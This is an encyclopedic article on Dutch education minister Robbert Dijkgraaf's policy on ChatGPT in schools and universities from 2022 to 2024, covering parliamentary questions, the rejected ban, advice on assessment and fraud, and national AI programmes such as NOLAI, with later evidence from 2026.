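# Robbert Dijkgraaf on ChatGPT and generative AI in education as Dutch minister, 2022–2024

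## Dijkgraaf's office and the arrival of ChatGPT in Dutch education

Robbert Dijkgraaf, a Dutch theoretical physicist, was Minister of Education, Culture and Science from January 2022 to July 2024. He had previously been president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot reached Dutch schools and universities towards the end of Dijkgraaf's first year in office. It writes essays, homework answers and computer code, and Dutch officials soon used it as their standard example of generative AI, artificial intelligence that produces text, images, code or sound on request. Over the following year and a half, Dijkgraaf answered parliament's questions about ChatGPT, spoke about it in public and signed several policy texts, most of them jointly with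 other cabinet members.

He sat in that cabinet for D66, a social-liberal party, and was new to politics. In June 2022 the higher education news agency HOP asked him how a scientist copes with the change, and the university papers of Eindhoven (Cursor) and Utrecht (DUB) ran the interview in English translation. In Cursor's version, *Minister Dijkgraaf*, he recalled often being told in The Hague, "then it becomes political". He took this to mean that rational preparation leads only as far as a crossroads, where someone has to choose a road. "You can't always let yourself be driven by the facts," he said, though his own habit was to wipe the blackboard clean and build up a problem from the beginning. The interviewer objected that the coalition had set aside a billion euros to compensate students under the loan system before anyone had looked into what those students needed. Dijkgraaf granted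 the point and replied that nature deals a physicist his cards too, and that he had sometimes hoped for a particle that turned out not to exist. DUB took its headline, *There are forces larger than yourself*, from that answer.

### What a Dutch education minister can decide

No minister can set aside Article 23 of the Dutch Constitution, which protects freedom of education. Citizens may found state-funded schools based on their own religious or educational convictions, and the article protects these schools' freedom to choose teaching materials and appoint teachers. Private boards run most Dutch schools. The Dutch Education Council (Onderwijsraad) is an independent body that has advised government and parliament for more than a century. Its *Publications from 2015*, a collection of English summaries, describes education policy as a concern of central government "together with more or less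 autonomous school boards".

The state still has considerable powers. It funds education, proposes laws, and sets national attainment targets and examination requirements. It also has a constitutional duty to ensure that every pupil and student gets teaching of sufficient quality. According to the Onderwijsraad's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2022*, an inspectorate monitors this quality in schools and vocational colleges, and a Dutch-Flemish accreditation body does most of the monitoring in higher education. A minister can therefore require schools to teach pupils about digital media and can fund help with it. But schools are primarily responsible for deciding whether a fifteen-year-old may use a chatbot for a book report and how the teacher grades the result.

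When the HOP interviewer remarked that ministers are forever "calling on" or "encouraging" institutions, Dijkgraaf answered that "the institutions are autonomous" and that new things have to grow from the bottom up. But he also claimed a national responsibility. His example was knowledge security, the protection of sensitive research, for which he wanted a national "dike watch" so that each research group would not have to work out its own approach. On the intake of foreign students, he argued that giving each farmer tools for his own stretch of dike does not protect the dike as a whole. He was not talking about AI, but the same reasoning is easy to apply to it. Universities would keep control of their examination rules, and the national government would handle problems that no university can solve alone.

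Dijkgraaf also shared his ministry (OCW) with a second minister, Dennis Wiersma of the liberal-conservative VVD. Wiersma was responsible for primary and secondary schools, and Dijkgraaf for tertiary education, which covered senior vocational schools (mbo), universities of applied sciences (hbo) and research universities (wo). When the Education Council gave advice on inspection, for example, Wiersma replied to the recommendations for schools on 21 November 2022, and Dijkgraaf replied to those for higher education two weeks later. ChatGPT affected both ministers' sectors. The first alarm came largely from secondary schools, which were Wiersma's responsibility, so several of the ministry's 2023 texts were written on behalf of both ministers.

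Two public organisations give practical help and advice on ICT, without telling institutions what to do. Kennisnet serves schools, and SURF serves tertiary education and research. Before ChatGPT, their concerns were broader. Kennisnet's annual plan, *Jaarplan 2022*, prioritises flexible education, the public values that ICT should serve, and privacy and cybersecurity. Schools and tertiary institutions differ in how much they need such help. In a letter to parliament (a published letter in which ministers set out policy) of 20 March 2023, Dijkgraaf and Wiersma observed that the large number of primary and secondary schools makes coordination difficult, whereas tertiary institutions are large enough to do more of the work themselves (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2023).

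### Two reports from before ChatGPT

In 2022 two advisory bodies examined how far this decentralised system could cope with digital technology. The first, the Rathenau Instituut, studies the social effects of science and technology. In February, a month after Dijkgraaf took office, it published *Naar hoogwaardig digitaal onderwijs* ("Towards high-quality digital education") (Karstens and Kool, 2022). The report covers four cases: adaptive learning software, which uses AI to fit exercises to a pupil's level; data on students' progress; distance learning; and open science. It examines how each affects three clusters of values, namely justice, humanity and autonomy.

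The results were mixed, sometimes even for a single value. Some pupils became more motivated when they could steer their own learning, but this varied greatly from child to child and depended partly on the home. Remote lessons were more efficient but offered less social contact. Karstens and Kool could draw no clear conclusion about whether pupils learn more with digital tools.

They nevertheless made twenty recommendations, in four lines of action:

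- Develop a vision (four recommendations). National government, the education sectors and individual institutions should each have a strategy, and should weigh matters such as screen time and loss of social contact openly, as political choices.
- Set requirements (six). The state should take responsibility for the system as a whole, enforce and where necessary tighten the law on data use, strengthen bodies such as SURF and Kennisnet, and consider taking parts of the digital infrastructure into public hands.
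- Offer support (five). This covers equal access to equipment, help and further training for teachers, and a firm place for digital education in teacher training.
- Stimulate research (five), above all into what pupils actually learn from digital materials. Under this heading Karstens and Kool also suggested quality marks for such materials and a more alert inspectorate.

Karstens and Kool's discussion of autonomy is the part most relevant to what a minister might do. A single school has little influence over a large technology company, so they thought joint action was almost unavoidable if institutions were to keep control over the content of their own teaching and research, which they saw as the autonomy that counts. On this view, national rules for suppliers protect the freedom of education. This is a good answer to people who cite that freedom as a reason for the ministry not to intervene,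 though it applies better to contracts and data than to what happens in lessons.

The House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, asked for the cabinet's reaction. In a letter published on 20 May 2022, Dijkgraaf said he expected to send it by the autumn at the latest (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2022). The House received it in March 2023, so the government had not yet given parliament its position on digital education when ChatGPT arrived.

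By then the ministers also had a second report. They had asked the Education Council what changes "intelligent technology" would bring to education, and the council published its study, *Inzet van intelligente technologie* ("Use of intelligent technology"), on 28 September 2022. Broekkamp (2023), in *Use of intelligent technology*, explained to an audience in Rabat that the council had divided education into its component processes, such as testing and feedback or building relationships with pupils. For each process, the council described a plausible good outcome and a plausible bad one, drawing on research literature, visits to institutions and interviews. The good outcomes included more independent learning, more inclusive teaching and higher motivation. The bad ones included less personal contact, less initiative, and unwanted standardisation, monitoring and profiling.

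The council expected intelligent technology to change education more deeply than earlier digitalisation had, because such software can act to some extent on its own. A marking or translation program takes over work that a teacher or pupil used to do, which shifts the division of roles in the classroom. The trade publication Computable emphasised the warning in its headline, *Leraren dreigen greep op onderwijs te verliezen* ("Teachers risk losing their grip on education", 2022). The council itself came to the more measured conclusion that intelligent technology had much to offer, but that not everything it made possible was desirable or necessary.

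The council therefore divided the work among teachers, school leaders and boards, and government. Teachers should use the technology to complement their own teaching, monitor how pupils interact with it, teach them to use it, and help to develop it. School leaders and boards should make sure that staff and pupils have enough digital literacy, which in Dutch policy covers information skills, media literacy, basic ICT skills and computational thinking. The government should set rules on privacy and data security, set general learning goals for digital literacy, regulate the market so that a few suppliers do not dominate it, and encourage tools that developers build together with teachers. Dijkgraaf and Wiersma later summarised this role as "facilitating" (translated). The Rathenau Instituut wanted firmer central direction than the council did, but both bodies rejected the idea that schools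 could manage alone.

Neither anticipated a free chatbot that could write a passable essay. VVD members pointed this out in April 2023, in the exchange published as the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), and added that the Rathenau Instituut had described AI's progress in processing language as slow. Dijkgraaf agreed that such a chatbot had not been foreseen, which he did not find surprising. Much of the advice was also hard to apply to ChatGPT, because it concerned software that schools select and buy. A government can influence those purchases through contracts, quality marks and rules for suppliers, but pupils could open a ChatGPT account at home without a school board buying anything.

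### January 2023: from homework to parliament

On 16 January 2023 the public broadcaster NOS reported that pupils were using ChatGPT for their homework without their teachers noticing. More than 250 pupils had responded to a call from its youth channel, NOS Stories. According to the magazine LINDA.'s account of the story, some had the program write a single paragraph or answer part of a question, while others had it produce whole reports and essays, and almost all said nobody had caught them. The English-language Dutch News article *All your own work?* (2023) quoted a third-year pupil on assignments that ask for an answer in one's own words: "no teacher is going to check exactly what my own words are".

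Those 250 came forward because they used the program, so their number doesn't show how common its use was. The VO-raad, the association of secondary schools, had received some reports of misuse but said it was too new to measure. Rajiv Girwar, a lecturer at a university of applied sciences in Rotterdam, said that almost all the students he had asked had tried the program. Opinions differed on how long students could keep up the deception. According to DutchReview's *Dutch students are using an artificial intelligence to complete their homework*, people could not detect the program's answers at all. Jan Riezebos, a professor in Groningen, thought that students who always relied on a chatbot would struggle as soon as they had to write without internet. He also wanted education to teach students to work with AI.

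On the day of the NOS report, lecturers at the University of Amsterdam attended a workshop on ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT workshop voor docenten*, Wiersma and Dawitz (2023) recorded how Jelle Zuidema, who teaches natural language processing there, explained the program. (This Wiersma is Emma Wiersma, not the minister.) He said that ChatGPT produces plausible continuations of a text. It has learned grammar and genre, but it cites no explicit source and is often wrong on content, and its makers did not optimise it for truthfulness. A pupil who handed in its work unread therefore risked submitting errors as well as being caught.

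Within a week, members of parliament had submitted three sets of questions that ministers must answer in writing. All three cited the NOS report, so the political debate was initially based on the same self-selected group of pupils.

D66, Dijkgraaf's own party, was the first to submit questions, on 18 January. In *De ontwikkelingen op het gebied van kunstmatige intelligentie*, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen (2023) put twelve questions to four ministers and a state secretary. They were worried about the quality of education, and asked what guidance teachers and schools had and how the government would prevent harm. They also asked the ministers to name benefits. More than half of the questions concerned matters other than schools: companies' ethical use of AI, the labour market, and whether the government's national AI action plan could keep up with developments.

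The VVD followed a day later, in the most hopeful tone of the three. In *Kunstmatige intelligentie in het onderwijs*, Paul, Van der Woude and colleagues (2023) wanted schools to make the best possible use of AI to enrich teaching while the government dealt with the risks. They feared that the system would not keep up, and asked whether school boards and teachers knew the dangers, how teachers and pupils were acquiring the skills, and whether the ministry itself had enough expertise. They also asked how vocational schools and universities, Dijkgraaf's field, were adapting, citing an article in the journal ScienceGuide about fighting ChatGPT with pen and paper. The VVD members recommended a free national AI course and talks with the Dutch AI Coalition.

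The only request for a ban came on 23 January from Olaf Ephraim of Groep Van Haga, a small breakaway group in the House. In *De tekstgenerator ChatGPT*, Ephraim (2023) called the program a marvellous technical development but thought it dangerous. He argued that pupils who let it write for them would not acquire writing skills they need all their lives to take part in society, and said that hackers were using it too. He passed on a warning against opening this "Pandora's box" (translated), citing an article in *The Atlantic* on the death of the student essay. He asked for an investigation and for measures to ban ChatGPT from classrooms and lecture halls, and suggested extra media literacy lessons to make pupils aware of what they would lose by using it. Although his complaint was mainly about secondary schools, he addressed it to Dijkgraaf and the state secretary for digital affairs, not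 to Wiersma. The ministers rejected the ban in March.

Ephraim's concern about writing did not depend on the ban. Many school assignments are meant to give pupils practice in writing, and a pupil who skips that practice loses something even if the teacher never finds out. Ephraim specifically mentioned writing, while the D66 and VVD members asked about quality and skills in general terms. He did not explain how a minister could enforce a ban on a program that pupils mostly used at home, in a system where schools decide on their own teaching.

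D66 had wanted answers to its questions before a committee debate on AI on 25 January, but they did not come in time. The Tweede Kamer's (2023) record of the debate lists the minister of economic affairs and the state secretary for digital affairs as present, but neither education minister. On 7 February Gunay Uslu, state secretary at Dijkgraaf's ministry, told the House that he was ill and that the answers would be late. Her notice appeared with the original questions as Dekker-Abdulaziz, Van Meenen and Uslu's *De ontwikkelingen op het gebied van kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023).

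Universities had to respond to ChatGPT before Dijkgraaf did. Van Loosbroek (2023), in *There is no stopping ChatGPT*, found lecturers in Leiden agonising over the program, with one complaint that it "puts a bomb under our testing model". Two days later, NL Times reported in *Dutch universities still struggling to uncover work written by ChatGPT* (2023) that universities said they could treat such text as academic fraud but had trouble proving where it came from. The University of Twente applied the ordinary rule that students may not present text they did not write as their own. Maastricht University went further, saying that even a student who openly admits to using ChatGPT can commit fraud if the use makes it impossible to assess the student's abilities.

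## March 2023: no ban on ChatGPT, and a call to change assessment

The government answered all three sets of questions in March 2023, about two months after receiving them. The D66 members got their reply on 13 March from Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digital affairs, and Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, who also wrote on behalf of Dijkgraaf, Wiersma and the minister of social affairs (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Dijkgraaf and Wiersma signed the replies to Ephraim and to the VVD members, also on behalf of Van Huffelen and Adriaansens. Both replies reached the House on 28 March. None of the three replies is therefore Dijkgraaf's alone, and some sentences appear almost word for word in more than one.

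The reply of 13 March is the most tentative. Van Huffelen and Adriaansens wrote that they did not yet know for certain what AI would mean for education, and that some teachers were worried while others saw opportunities. They began their discussion of the labour market with a paragraph generated by ChatGPT, and labelled it as such.

### The reply to the request for a ban

Dijkgraaf and Wiersma respond to Ephraim's request for an investigation and a ban in two answers (Tweede Kamer, 2023). They first say that generative AI can save time and help people find information, and that AI more broadly can fit teaching to the individual pupil and reduce teachers' workload. Then they list risks, including biased answers, threats to pupils' privacy and autonomy, disinformation and phishing. They conclude that anyone using AI in education should pay attention to both the benefits and the risks.

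They then wrote that the cabinet was already exploring AI in education, citing the 2022 reports by the Rathenau Instituut and the Education Council, and a research programme that would run until 2035 at NOLAI, a new AI laboratory for schools. They ended by saying that educational institutions were "first to act" (translated) in deciding whether and how to use ChatGPT in the classroom.

This is a thin response to the request for an investigation. The two reports predate ChatGPT and NOLAI works only for schools, so nothing on the list dealt with ChatGPT in higher education. The ministers did not directly answer the request for a ban, and readers have to infer the refusal from the last sentence. They did not say that they lacked the power to impose a ban or that nobody could enforce it, although the constitutional freedom of schools would have given them an obvious argument. Since schools could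 decide "whether" to use ChatGPT, a school that wanted a ban could impose one. The ministers also left open when the government would step in. The closest thing to a commitment is the promise, in the reply of 13 March, to consider further steps if existing rules and measures fall short.

Institutions have mostly used this freedom to regulate ChatGPT. Poama, of Leiden University, writes in *GenAI and assessment* that some universities banned it soon after its launch, but that such bans are now rare. In late 2024, the Education Inspectorate, part of the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, surveyed about 230 examination boards, which determine whether students have earned their degrees. Its report on higher education, published a year later, found that very few institutions explicitly prohibited generative AI, because they could hardly enforce a ban.

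Individual lecturers have often ended up making the decision. The University of Twente's *What is the essential advice for UT teachers on AI and assessment?* leaves it to them where no wider policy exists. *The fraudster is hiding in your pocket* (Bongers, Boshuizen and van Loosbroek, 2026) describes how William Michael Schmidli, a lecturer in Leiden, has his master's students sign a promise not to use AI. One student who wanted him as a thesis supervisor replied that she would find someone else.

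Students therefore face rules that differ from course to course. Only 43% of the examination boards in the inspectorate's survey thought students knew when AI use counted as fraud, and students have asked for rules that cover a whole institution or even all of higher education. Dijkgraaf had options other than a ban. In 2023 he could, for instance, have pressed universities to agree on a shared definition of fraud while letting each decide whether to allow ChatGPT.

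### Teaching writing and grading it

Dijkgraaf and Wiersma partly agreed with Ephraim about writing. They did not consider ChatGPT suitable for teaching writing skills. They wrote that it could produce an explanatory text very quickly but could not derive meaning or context from that text, so critical reading, analysing texts and applying knowledge would become more important. The reply of 13 March makes nearly the same argument. This argument does not fully answer Ephraim's concern about lost practice, because a program that is useless for teaching students to write can still be very good at writing for them.

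The two sets of answers from 28 March give different practical advice on assessment. Dijkgraaf and Wiersma told Ephraim that teachers could assess pupils and students on the writing process as well as the final product. In the reply to the VVD, which the Tweede Kamer (2023) published separately, they suggested assessing pupils on the writing process instead of the final product. Both texts offer written work in class with pen and paper as an alternative. The difference has a large effect on a grade, but the ministers do not explain it, and it may just be careless editing.

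Suppose a pupil has to write 800 words at home on lowering the voting age. The teacher gives one mark for the text and another for the process, judged from an outline, notes on sources, a first draft and a short conversation. The pupil has ChatGPT write the essay, does little else, and gets 8 out of 10 for the text and 3 for the process. The grade is 6.0, a pass on the Dutch scale, if the text counts for 60% and the process for 40%, but 3 if only the process counts.

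A classmate works hard but writes badly, and gets a 4 for the text and an 8 for the process. Counting both gives 5.6, a narrow pass, while counting only the process gives an 8 for a poor essay. So under the advice to Ephraim, a pupil who did no work can pass with a chatbot's text, while under the advice to the VVD, the grade no longer shows how well a pupil writes. A teacher could fix the first problem by requiring a pass on both parts, but the ministers did not go into such details.

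Evidence of the writing process can also be faked, because a chatbot will produce an outline and a clumsy first draft as readily as a finished essay. A conversation with the pupil is harder to fake, but a teacher with five classes of 28 would need more than 23 hours to talk to each pupil for ten minutes. Writing by hand in class takes much less of the teacher's time and leaves little doubt about who wrote the text, but a 50-minute lesson is too short for research or serious revision, which are part of what a longer essay is supposed to teach.

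### Fraud

The ministers said little about fraud. Van Huffelen and Adriaansens acknowledged that pupils and students could use ChatGPT to cheat on writing assignments, and Dijkgraaf and Wiersma told the VVD that they knew of cases. They gave no numbers and did not say what counted as fraud. The ministers again said that teachers and programmes should respond first, and that teachers could reduce ChatGPT's effect on the learning process by changing how they taught. None of the three replies mentions detection software.

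Universities had reached conclusions similar to the ministers' a month earlier. In February 2023, according to NL Times, Nyenrode Business University suggested supervised tests, and Utrecht University suggested having students explain how they reached their views. Another idea was to require very recent sources, which ChatGPT might not cover, but this is less effective now that chatbots can search the web. OpenAI had also released a program to recognise text from its own model, but the University of Twente did not fully trust it. Twente saw recognising AI text as "the beginning" of a conversation with a student and "never the completion".

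Later policy and experience have supported Twente's caution. Utrecht University's *AI and assessments* forbids staff to confront students with the results of AI detection software or to use them as evidence of fraud. Nearly 80% of the examination boards in the inspectorate's survey had dealt with AI-related fraud, and more than 80% found it harder to prove than other fraud. Boards explained that they needed a confession or had to catch the student in the act, which is practically impossible with work done at home. The political science board in Leiden told Bongers and colleagues that it had received fifteen fraud reports in the previous academic year, often involving AI, and could not prove nine of them. Ordinary plagiarism software does not help either, because generated text does not match any existing source. Suzan Verberne, who chairs Leiden's computer science board, therefore now finds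 a very low overlap score suspicious.

The Council of State also requires good evidence of AI fraud, not just a suspicion. Linthorst (2026), in *AI in scriptie is niet altijd fraude, oordeelt hoogste onderwijsrechter* ("AI in a thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court"), reports on three judgments it gave that summer. It cleared one student whose thesis contained invented references. He had admitted at once that he had used ChatGPT to reformat his bibliography, and could show an earlier version without the errors. Two other students lost their cases. Teachers need students to keep drafts if they are to grade the process, and those drafts can evidently also help honest students defend themselves.

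### Can a chatbot derive meaning from a text?

Researchers still disagree about whether language models understand anything. Peter van Baalen, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, sided with the sceptics in his farewell lecture of February 2026. In *Van digitaal onbehagen naar grip op AI in het hoger onderwijs* (van Baalen, 2026), he describes chatbots as systems that predict the next word and have no grasp of reality, but he also says they often perform far above human level at tasks such as summarising and structuring text. To summarise a text well, a system has to identify what matters in it and how its parts relate, whatever we call that ability.

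The ministers were wrong about what pupils can get out of ChatGPT, which teachers need to know. A pupil can paste in a newspaper column, ask what its writer means and whom the writer is arguing against, and get a usable answer. A teacher who trusted the ministers' claim and replaced a take-home essay with take-home questions about a text would have gained very little. Signs of this had appeared by the end of 2023, the year ChatGPT passed an important American medical exam. The inspectorate later cited that result as a warning about standard exam questions.

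The ministers concluded that critical reading would matter more, and this conclusion has better support than the argument they gave for it. Van Baalen mainly worries that users cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong unless they already know the subject or keep checking. Examination boards in Leiden report now seeing essays that look original but contain invented sources and quotations. A critical reader has a chance of noticing these, while style offers fewer clues as models write better.

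### Does changing the assessment help?

By late 2024 many programmes had done roughly what the ministers advised. Just under 60% of the examination boards said their programmes had started or largely finished adapting forms of assessment. Some programmes now judged the learning process as well as the final product, as in the advice to Ephraim, and others moved tests into a controlled room, sometimes with pen and paper. One university board said about a hundred courses had reconsidered their tests and nearly all had changed them, "an enormous job" (translated). *Initial Exploration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the higher education accreditation body NVAO, found that programmes had responded with interviews and more on-site exams, and that some banned the use of generative AI while many others permitted it. The University of Amsterdam advises lecturers to grade reasoning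 more heavily than polish, and to test language skills under supervision in courses meant to teach them.

A Norwegian study, *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), gives some idea of how much the form of an exam can matter. It compares 1,066 grades from five years of a compulsory course on organisation and leadership. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use any tool. In 2025, they took it in a supervised hall without aids. The course content, grading criteria and main examiner stayed the same. Between 3% and 6% of students failed in each of the earlier years, compared with 18.4% in 2025. There were fewer Bs and Cs in 2025, while the share of As hardly changed.

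The researchers consider it plausible that AI had been helping the weakest students pass, but they had no data on who used it. The new exam also took away books and notes and added time pressure and nerves. Few students can have used a chatbot in 2021 and 2022, yet hardly any failed the take-home exam in those years either. Much of the rise in failures may therefore come from the change to a closed-book exam, unless the 2025 students had also learned less because they had come to rely on AI. A safer conclusion is that the take-home exam and the exam in the hall do not test the same thing.

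Dijkgraaf and Wiersma had also claimed that a different form of teaching would limit the consequences for learning. A supervised exam can reveal that a student has learned too little, but only after the term is over. Van Baalen describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary school pupils did better at mathematics practice with an AI tutor, but then did worse than the other pupils in a final exam without it. He contrasts this with a study in which Harvard physics students who worked at home with an AI tutor built around the course's teaching method learned considerably more than those who attended an active-learning class. On this evidence, the ministers were right that teaching design matters, but so does the design of the tool, which they did not discuss in their advice on assessment.

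Theses have changed least. NVAO found it striking that neither programmes nor review panels explicitly addressed the risk to them. In October 2026 the broadcaster RTL published an analysis of hundreds of master's theses from twelve universities. According to *RTL: Meer dan de helft van de masterscripties bevat teksten van AI* (Bergshoeff, 2026), 59% of them contained traces of generative AI, and in 14% a chatbot had supplied more than half the text. The Amsterdam university magazine Folia ran 50 bachelor's theses in economics and business through the detector Pangram, which flagged 48. These figures are estimates and would not prove that any single student committed fraud. EenVandaag's *Grote groep studenten gebruikt AI voor scriptie* (2026) gives RTL's result as one student in five. Still, the figures suggest that AI-written text is common where students write long pieces unsupervised. Rianne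 Letschert, the education minister at the time, called it fraud and wanted universities to act.

April 2026 guidance from mathematicians at Radboud University (2026) provides for a separate interview about a thesis if both readers doubt that it is original. A student who can explain the content and sources keeps the grade, and one who cannot is reported to the examination board. Welingelichte Kringen's *94 procent van de studenten gebruikt AI* (2026) reports that England's regulator wants exams back in exam halls and is threatening universities with sanctions, which is more compulsion than Dijkgraaf ever proposed.

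### The case for letting students use it

Some academics think the effort to keep AI out is partly misplaced. Bas Haring, a philosopher in Leiden, let one student discuss the progress of her thesis with ChatGPT instead of with him, and was pleased with the result. In Erasmus Magazine's *‘You’re basically stupid if you don’t use ChatGPT’* he calls a complete ban nonsensical, because students will use AI at home anyway. He compares good use of a chatbot to working with a critical supervisor who offers ideas without spelling everything out. He argues that students should be allowed to outsource part of their thinking, and that the thesis defence will quickly show whether the work is theirs. Some of the people the inspectorate interviewed also argued that chatbots can make education fairer, because they can help students overcome a fear of writing and give them support that others used to pay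 for. That only works if everyone has access to an equally good version.

Verberne objects that students "don't learn if they don't do it themselves". Haring accepts that students are probably learning less well to think for themselves, but says that a ban will not solve this. The two disagree mostly about which tasks a student has to master unaided. Under Leiden University's *Using AI in written assignments* (2026), a framework from its law school, lecturers decide this for each assignment. They choose one of four levels of permitted use, explain the choice and state what they will assess.

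In the reply of 13 March 2023, Van Huffelen and Adriaansens had pointed out that calculators and computers also greatly affected education, and that classes now use them all the time. Dijkgraaf and Wiersma did not repeat this comparison two weeks later. It is imperfect, because a calculator does one step of a mathematics problem, whereas a chatbot can write the whole essay, including the argument the teacher wanted to see. Haring uses the calculator example more carefully. He says that children learn to do sums before they get a calculator, yet people are worse at mental arithmetic than they were a century ago. He would consider having students write by hand, or in a booth, at the start of a degree and allowing more AI later.

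## March to July 2023: what the ministry itself would do

On 20 March 2023, eight days before the House received the refusal of Ephraim's proposed ban, Dijkgraaf and Wiersma wrote to it about the ministry's own role. The letter, from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, was their long-awaited reaction to the two advisory reports of 2022. It was also their reply to a D66 motion of 1 February, *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen* (2023), which asked the cabinet to develop an AI strategy for education "in the short term" (translated) to minimise the harm from AI and maximise the benefits.

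In the letter's separate passage on ChatGPT, Dijkgraaf and Wiersma wrote that many pupils, students and teachers already used it, for instance to make difficult homework manageable or to spend less time preparing lessons. They shared the worries about teachers' autonomy, learners' skills and trust in assignments and theses, but also stressed AI's potential. They listed four questions that institutions could not answer alone: how to support teachers in renewing their lessons, how to stop AI from widening the digital divide, how to protect values such as privacy and equal opportunities when AI is used in education, and how to let schools and universities steer innovation themselves.

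The ministers did not yet have answers to the four questions, and wrote that the ministry was looking for them with the education sector, outside experts, Kennisnet and SURF. None of the questions is about fraud or what a thesis still proves, although the ministers had just said they shared concerns about trust in theses.

The strategy D66 wanted would be two documents, both promised for before the summer. Wiersma would write a long-term vision and digitalisation agenda for schools, and the other document would set out a vision for tertiary education. Only the schools document was ready in early July. Meanwhile, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) had asked for a vision of generative AI across all policy areas, and the cabinet had started on one. Three years later, Rooderkerk, Biekman and De Beer (2026), in *Motie van het lid Rooderkerk c.s.*, again asked for a strategy on responsible AI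 use in tertiary education.

### The programmes and their results

The ministry's plans consisted mostly of programmes, and much of the money came from the National Growth Fund, a government investment fund. NOLAI, a lab where schools, researchers and companies develop and test AI products together, received €80 million for ten years. It opened on 6 October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and its first projects with schools would not start until the autumn of 2023. The lab could help produce better tools in the long run, but that spring it had little to offer teachers who suspected that students had used ChatGPT to write their essays.

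In tertiary education, 113 institutions would spend eight years building shared digital infrastructure and exchanging knowledge through the Digitaliseringsimpuls Onderwijs, a programme soon renamed Npuls. AI was a small part of it. When the VVD asked about universities and vocational schools, the ministers pointed to the programme's Centers for Teaching and Learning, which would give lecturers access to national ICT services and expertise, adapted to each institution. By July, Npuls also had a pilot hub for study data and AI, meant to collect good practice and develop national services in response to the sector's questions.

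The VVD had also asked how many people had done the free national AI course. In the answers of 28 March, which the Tweede Kamer published, Dijkgraaf and Wiersma replied that 364,000 people had registered for it, a figure that does not show how many finished. Separate courses for sectors such as health care, energy and education had reached another 50,000 people, and ChatGPT had sharply increased participation in the education course.

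The other two measures concerned digital literacy in schools. An expertise centre would open in 2023 to inform and help teachers, school leaders and boards. The ministry was also having core objectives drawn up, which set out in law what schools must teach, and drafts were due at the end of 2023. These objectives were the most far-reaching item in the letter, because every school would have to follow them, and they were compatible with the constitutional freedom of education.

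The objectives have taken a long time. Barend Last, a primary school teacher and education specialist who advised the House on AI in April 2026, writes in *AI in het funderend onderwijs* (2026) that they apply from 2027 and name AI explicitly. A pupil who was twelve when ChatGPT came out will be sixteen or seventeen by then. Last thinks the objectives focus too narrowly on how AI works and how to use it safely, and neglect what children experience with it, such as talking aloud to the chatbot in Snapchat. He nevertheless advised the House to accept them and concentrate on turning them into good lessons. The need is considerable. Last reports that Dutch secondary pupils scored below the international average on computational thinking in the study that the ministers had chosen as a baseline.

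NOLAI has grown, and its page *Nationaal Onderwijslab AI* mentions dozens of projects with schools throughout the country. Radboud University's *National Growth Fund finances further AI innovation by NOLAI* announced a further €63 million, of which €11.9 million was unconditional, to turn prototypes into products, support young companies and extend the research. The first pilot adds predictions of pupils' progress to the adaptive learning software of the company Snappet. The project and funding figures do not show whether pupils learn more. For its *Midterm Review NOLAI*, the research firm Dialogic is examining the lab's effectiveness and the assumptions behind it on behalf of the two ministries involved. Its report is due by the end of October 2026. Last had already argued for continuing and enlarging NOLAI, because teachers need to work out with others how AI can serve their teaching.

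### Dijkgraaf alone in charge

Wiersma resigned on 23 June 2023. Government of the Netherlands' *Resignation of the Minister for Primary and Secondary Education* (2023) announced that Dijkgraaf would take over his responsibilities until a new minister arrived. Wiersma's successor, Mariëlle Paul, was one of the VVD members who had asked the January questions about AI. Staatscourant's *Besluit van 18 juli 2023 nr. 2023001748* (2023) records her appointment. For about four weeks, Dijkgraaf was responsible for schools as well as tertiary education. During that time he answered the House's questions about the March letter and signed two letters on schools, one about phones and one about digitalisation.

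Dijkgraaf took political responsibility for all three texts, which are in the first person singular, but he did not necessarily write them. On 30 June officials gave him the phone letter to sign. They explained in their covering note, Ministerie van OCW's *Kamerbrief standpunt mobiele telefoons in de klas* (2023), that the letter recorded the outcome of a process Wiersma had led.

His replies to the House, dated 5 July and published by the Tweede Kamer, repeat much of what the two ministers had written in March but are more specific on discrimination. D66 had brought up exam-monitoring software that failed to recognise a black student. Dijkgraaf replied that institutions now used such software only in particular cases, such as for students who are top-level athletes or have fragile health, and that SURF was exploring how to include public values in purchasing conditions. On bias in generative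 AI, he referred to the interior ministry's plans to monitor and combat discrimination in algorithms and data.

His answer on disinformation was weaker. The VVD members had described chatbots that present outdated or false information as fact, which other systems then rephrase and spread. Dijkgraaf repeated the March warning that people could misuse generative AI for disinformation and phishing, and again called for critical reading. But the errors the VVD members described can occur without misuse, since a pupil who asks an honest question can get a wrong answer.

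The VVD also asked whether adaptive learning software could replace private tutoring. Dijkgraaf replied that parents should not need to buy tutoring at all, and that AI could supplement a school's extra help but might not be able to replace it. He cited the Education Council's finding that pupils gain most when such software is used in addition to a teacher's explanation. He said the software had not yet reduced teachers' workload because, with most products, the teacher still instructs the whole class and has to act to give individual pupils something different. Fully automatic software would take over that work, but Dutch teachers generally prefer to stay in control.

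Dijkgraaf wrote that adaptive learning was an option for pupils who were already good at a subject and could work independently, but that slower pupils and those with a poor start might benefit less. The VVD had suggested that strong pupils made progress because they were finally working at the right level. Dijkgraaf said the causes needed more research and left the question to NOLAI.

Later findings on chatbots are similar, though a chatbot is a different tool. Last cites a 2026 OECD report in which about a third of pupils mainly used AI to get ready-made solutions, and only 20% used it to organise their learning, such as by planning their study. He adds that pupils from advantaged homes more readily use AI as a tutor, while others more readily use it as a shortcut. If he is right, even free access to the same chatbot can widen the gap between pupils.

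### High-risk AI under European law

In both March and July the ministers counted on the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, for legal safeguards. The draft divided AI systems into four groups. It banned those with unacceptable risks, set strict requirements for high-risk systems, imposed transparency duties on some others, and left the rest mostly unregulated. Most of the obligations concerned the high-risk group.

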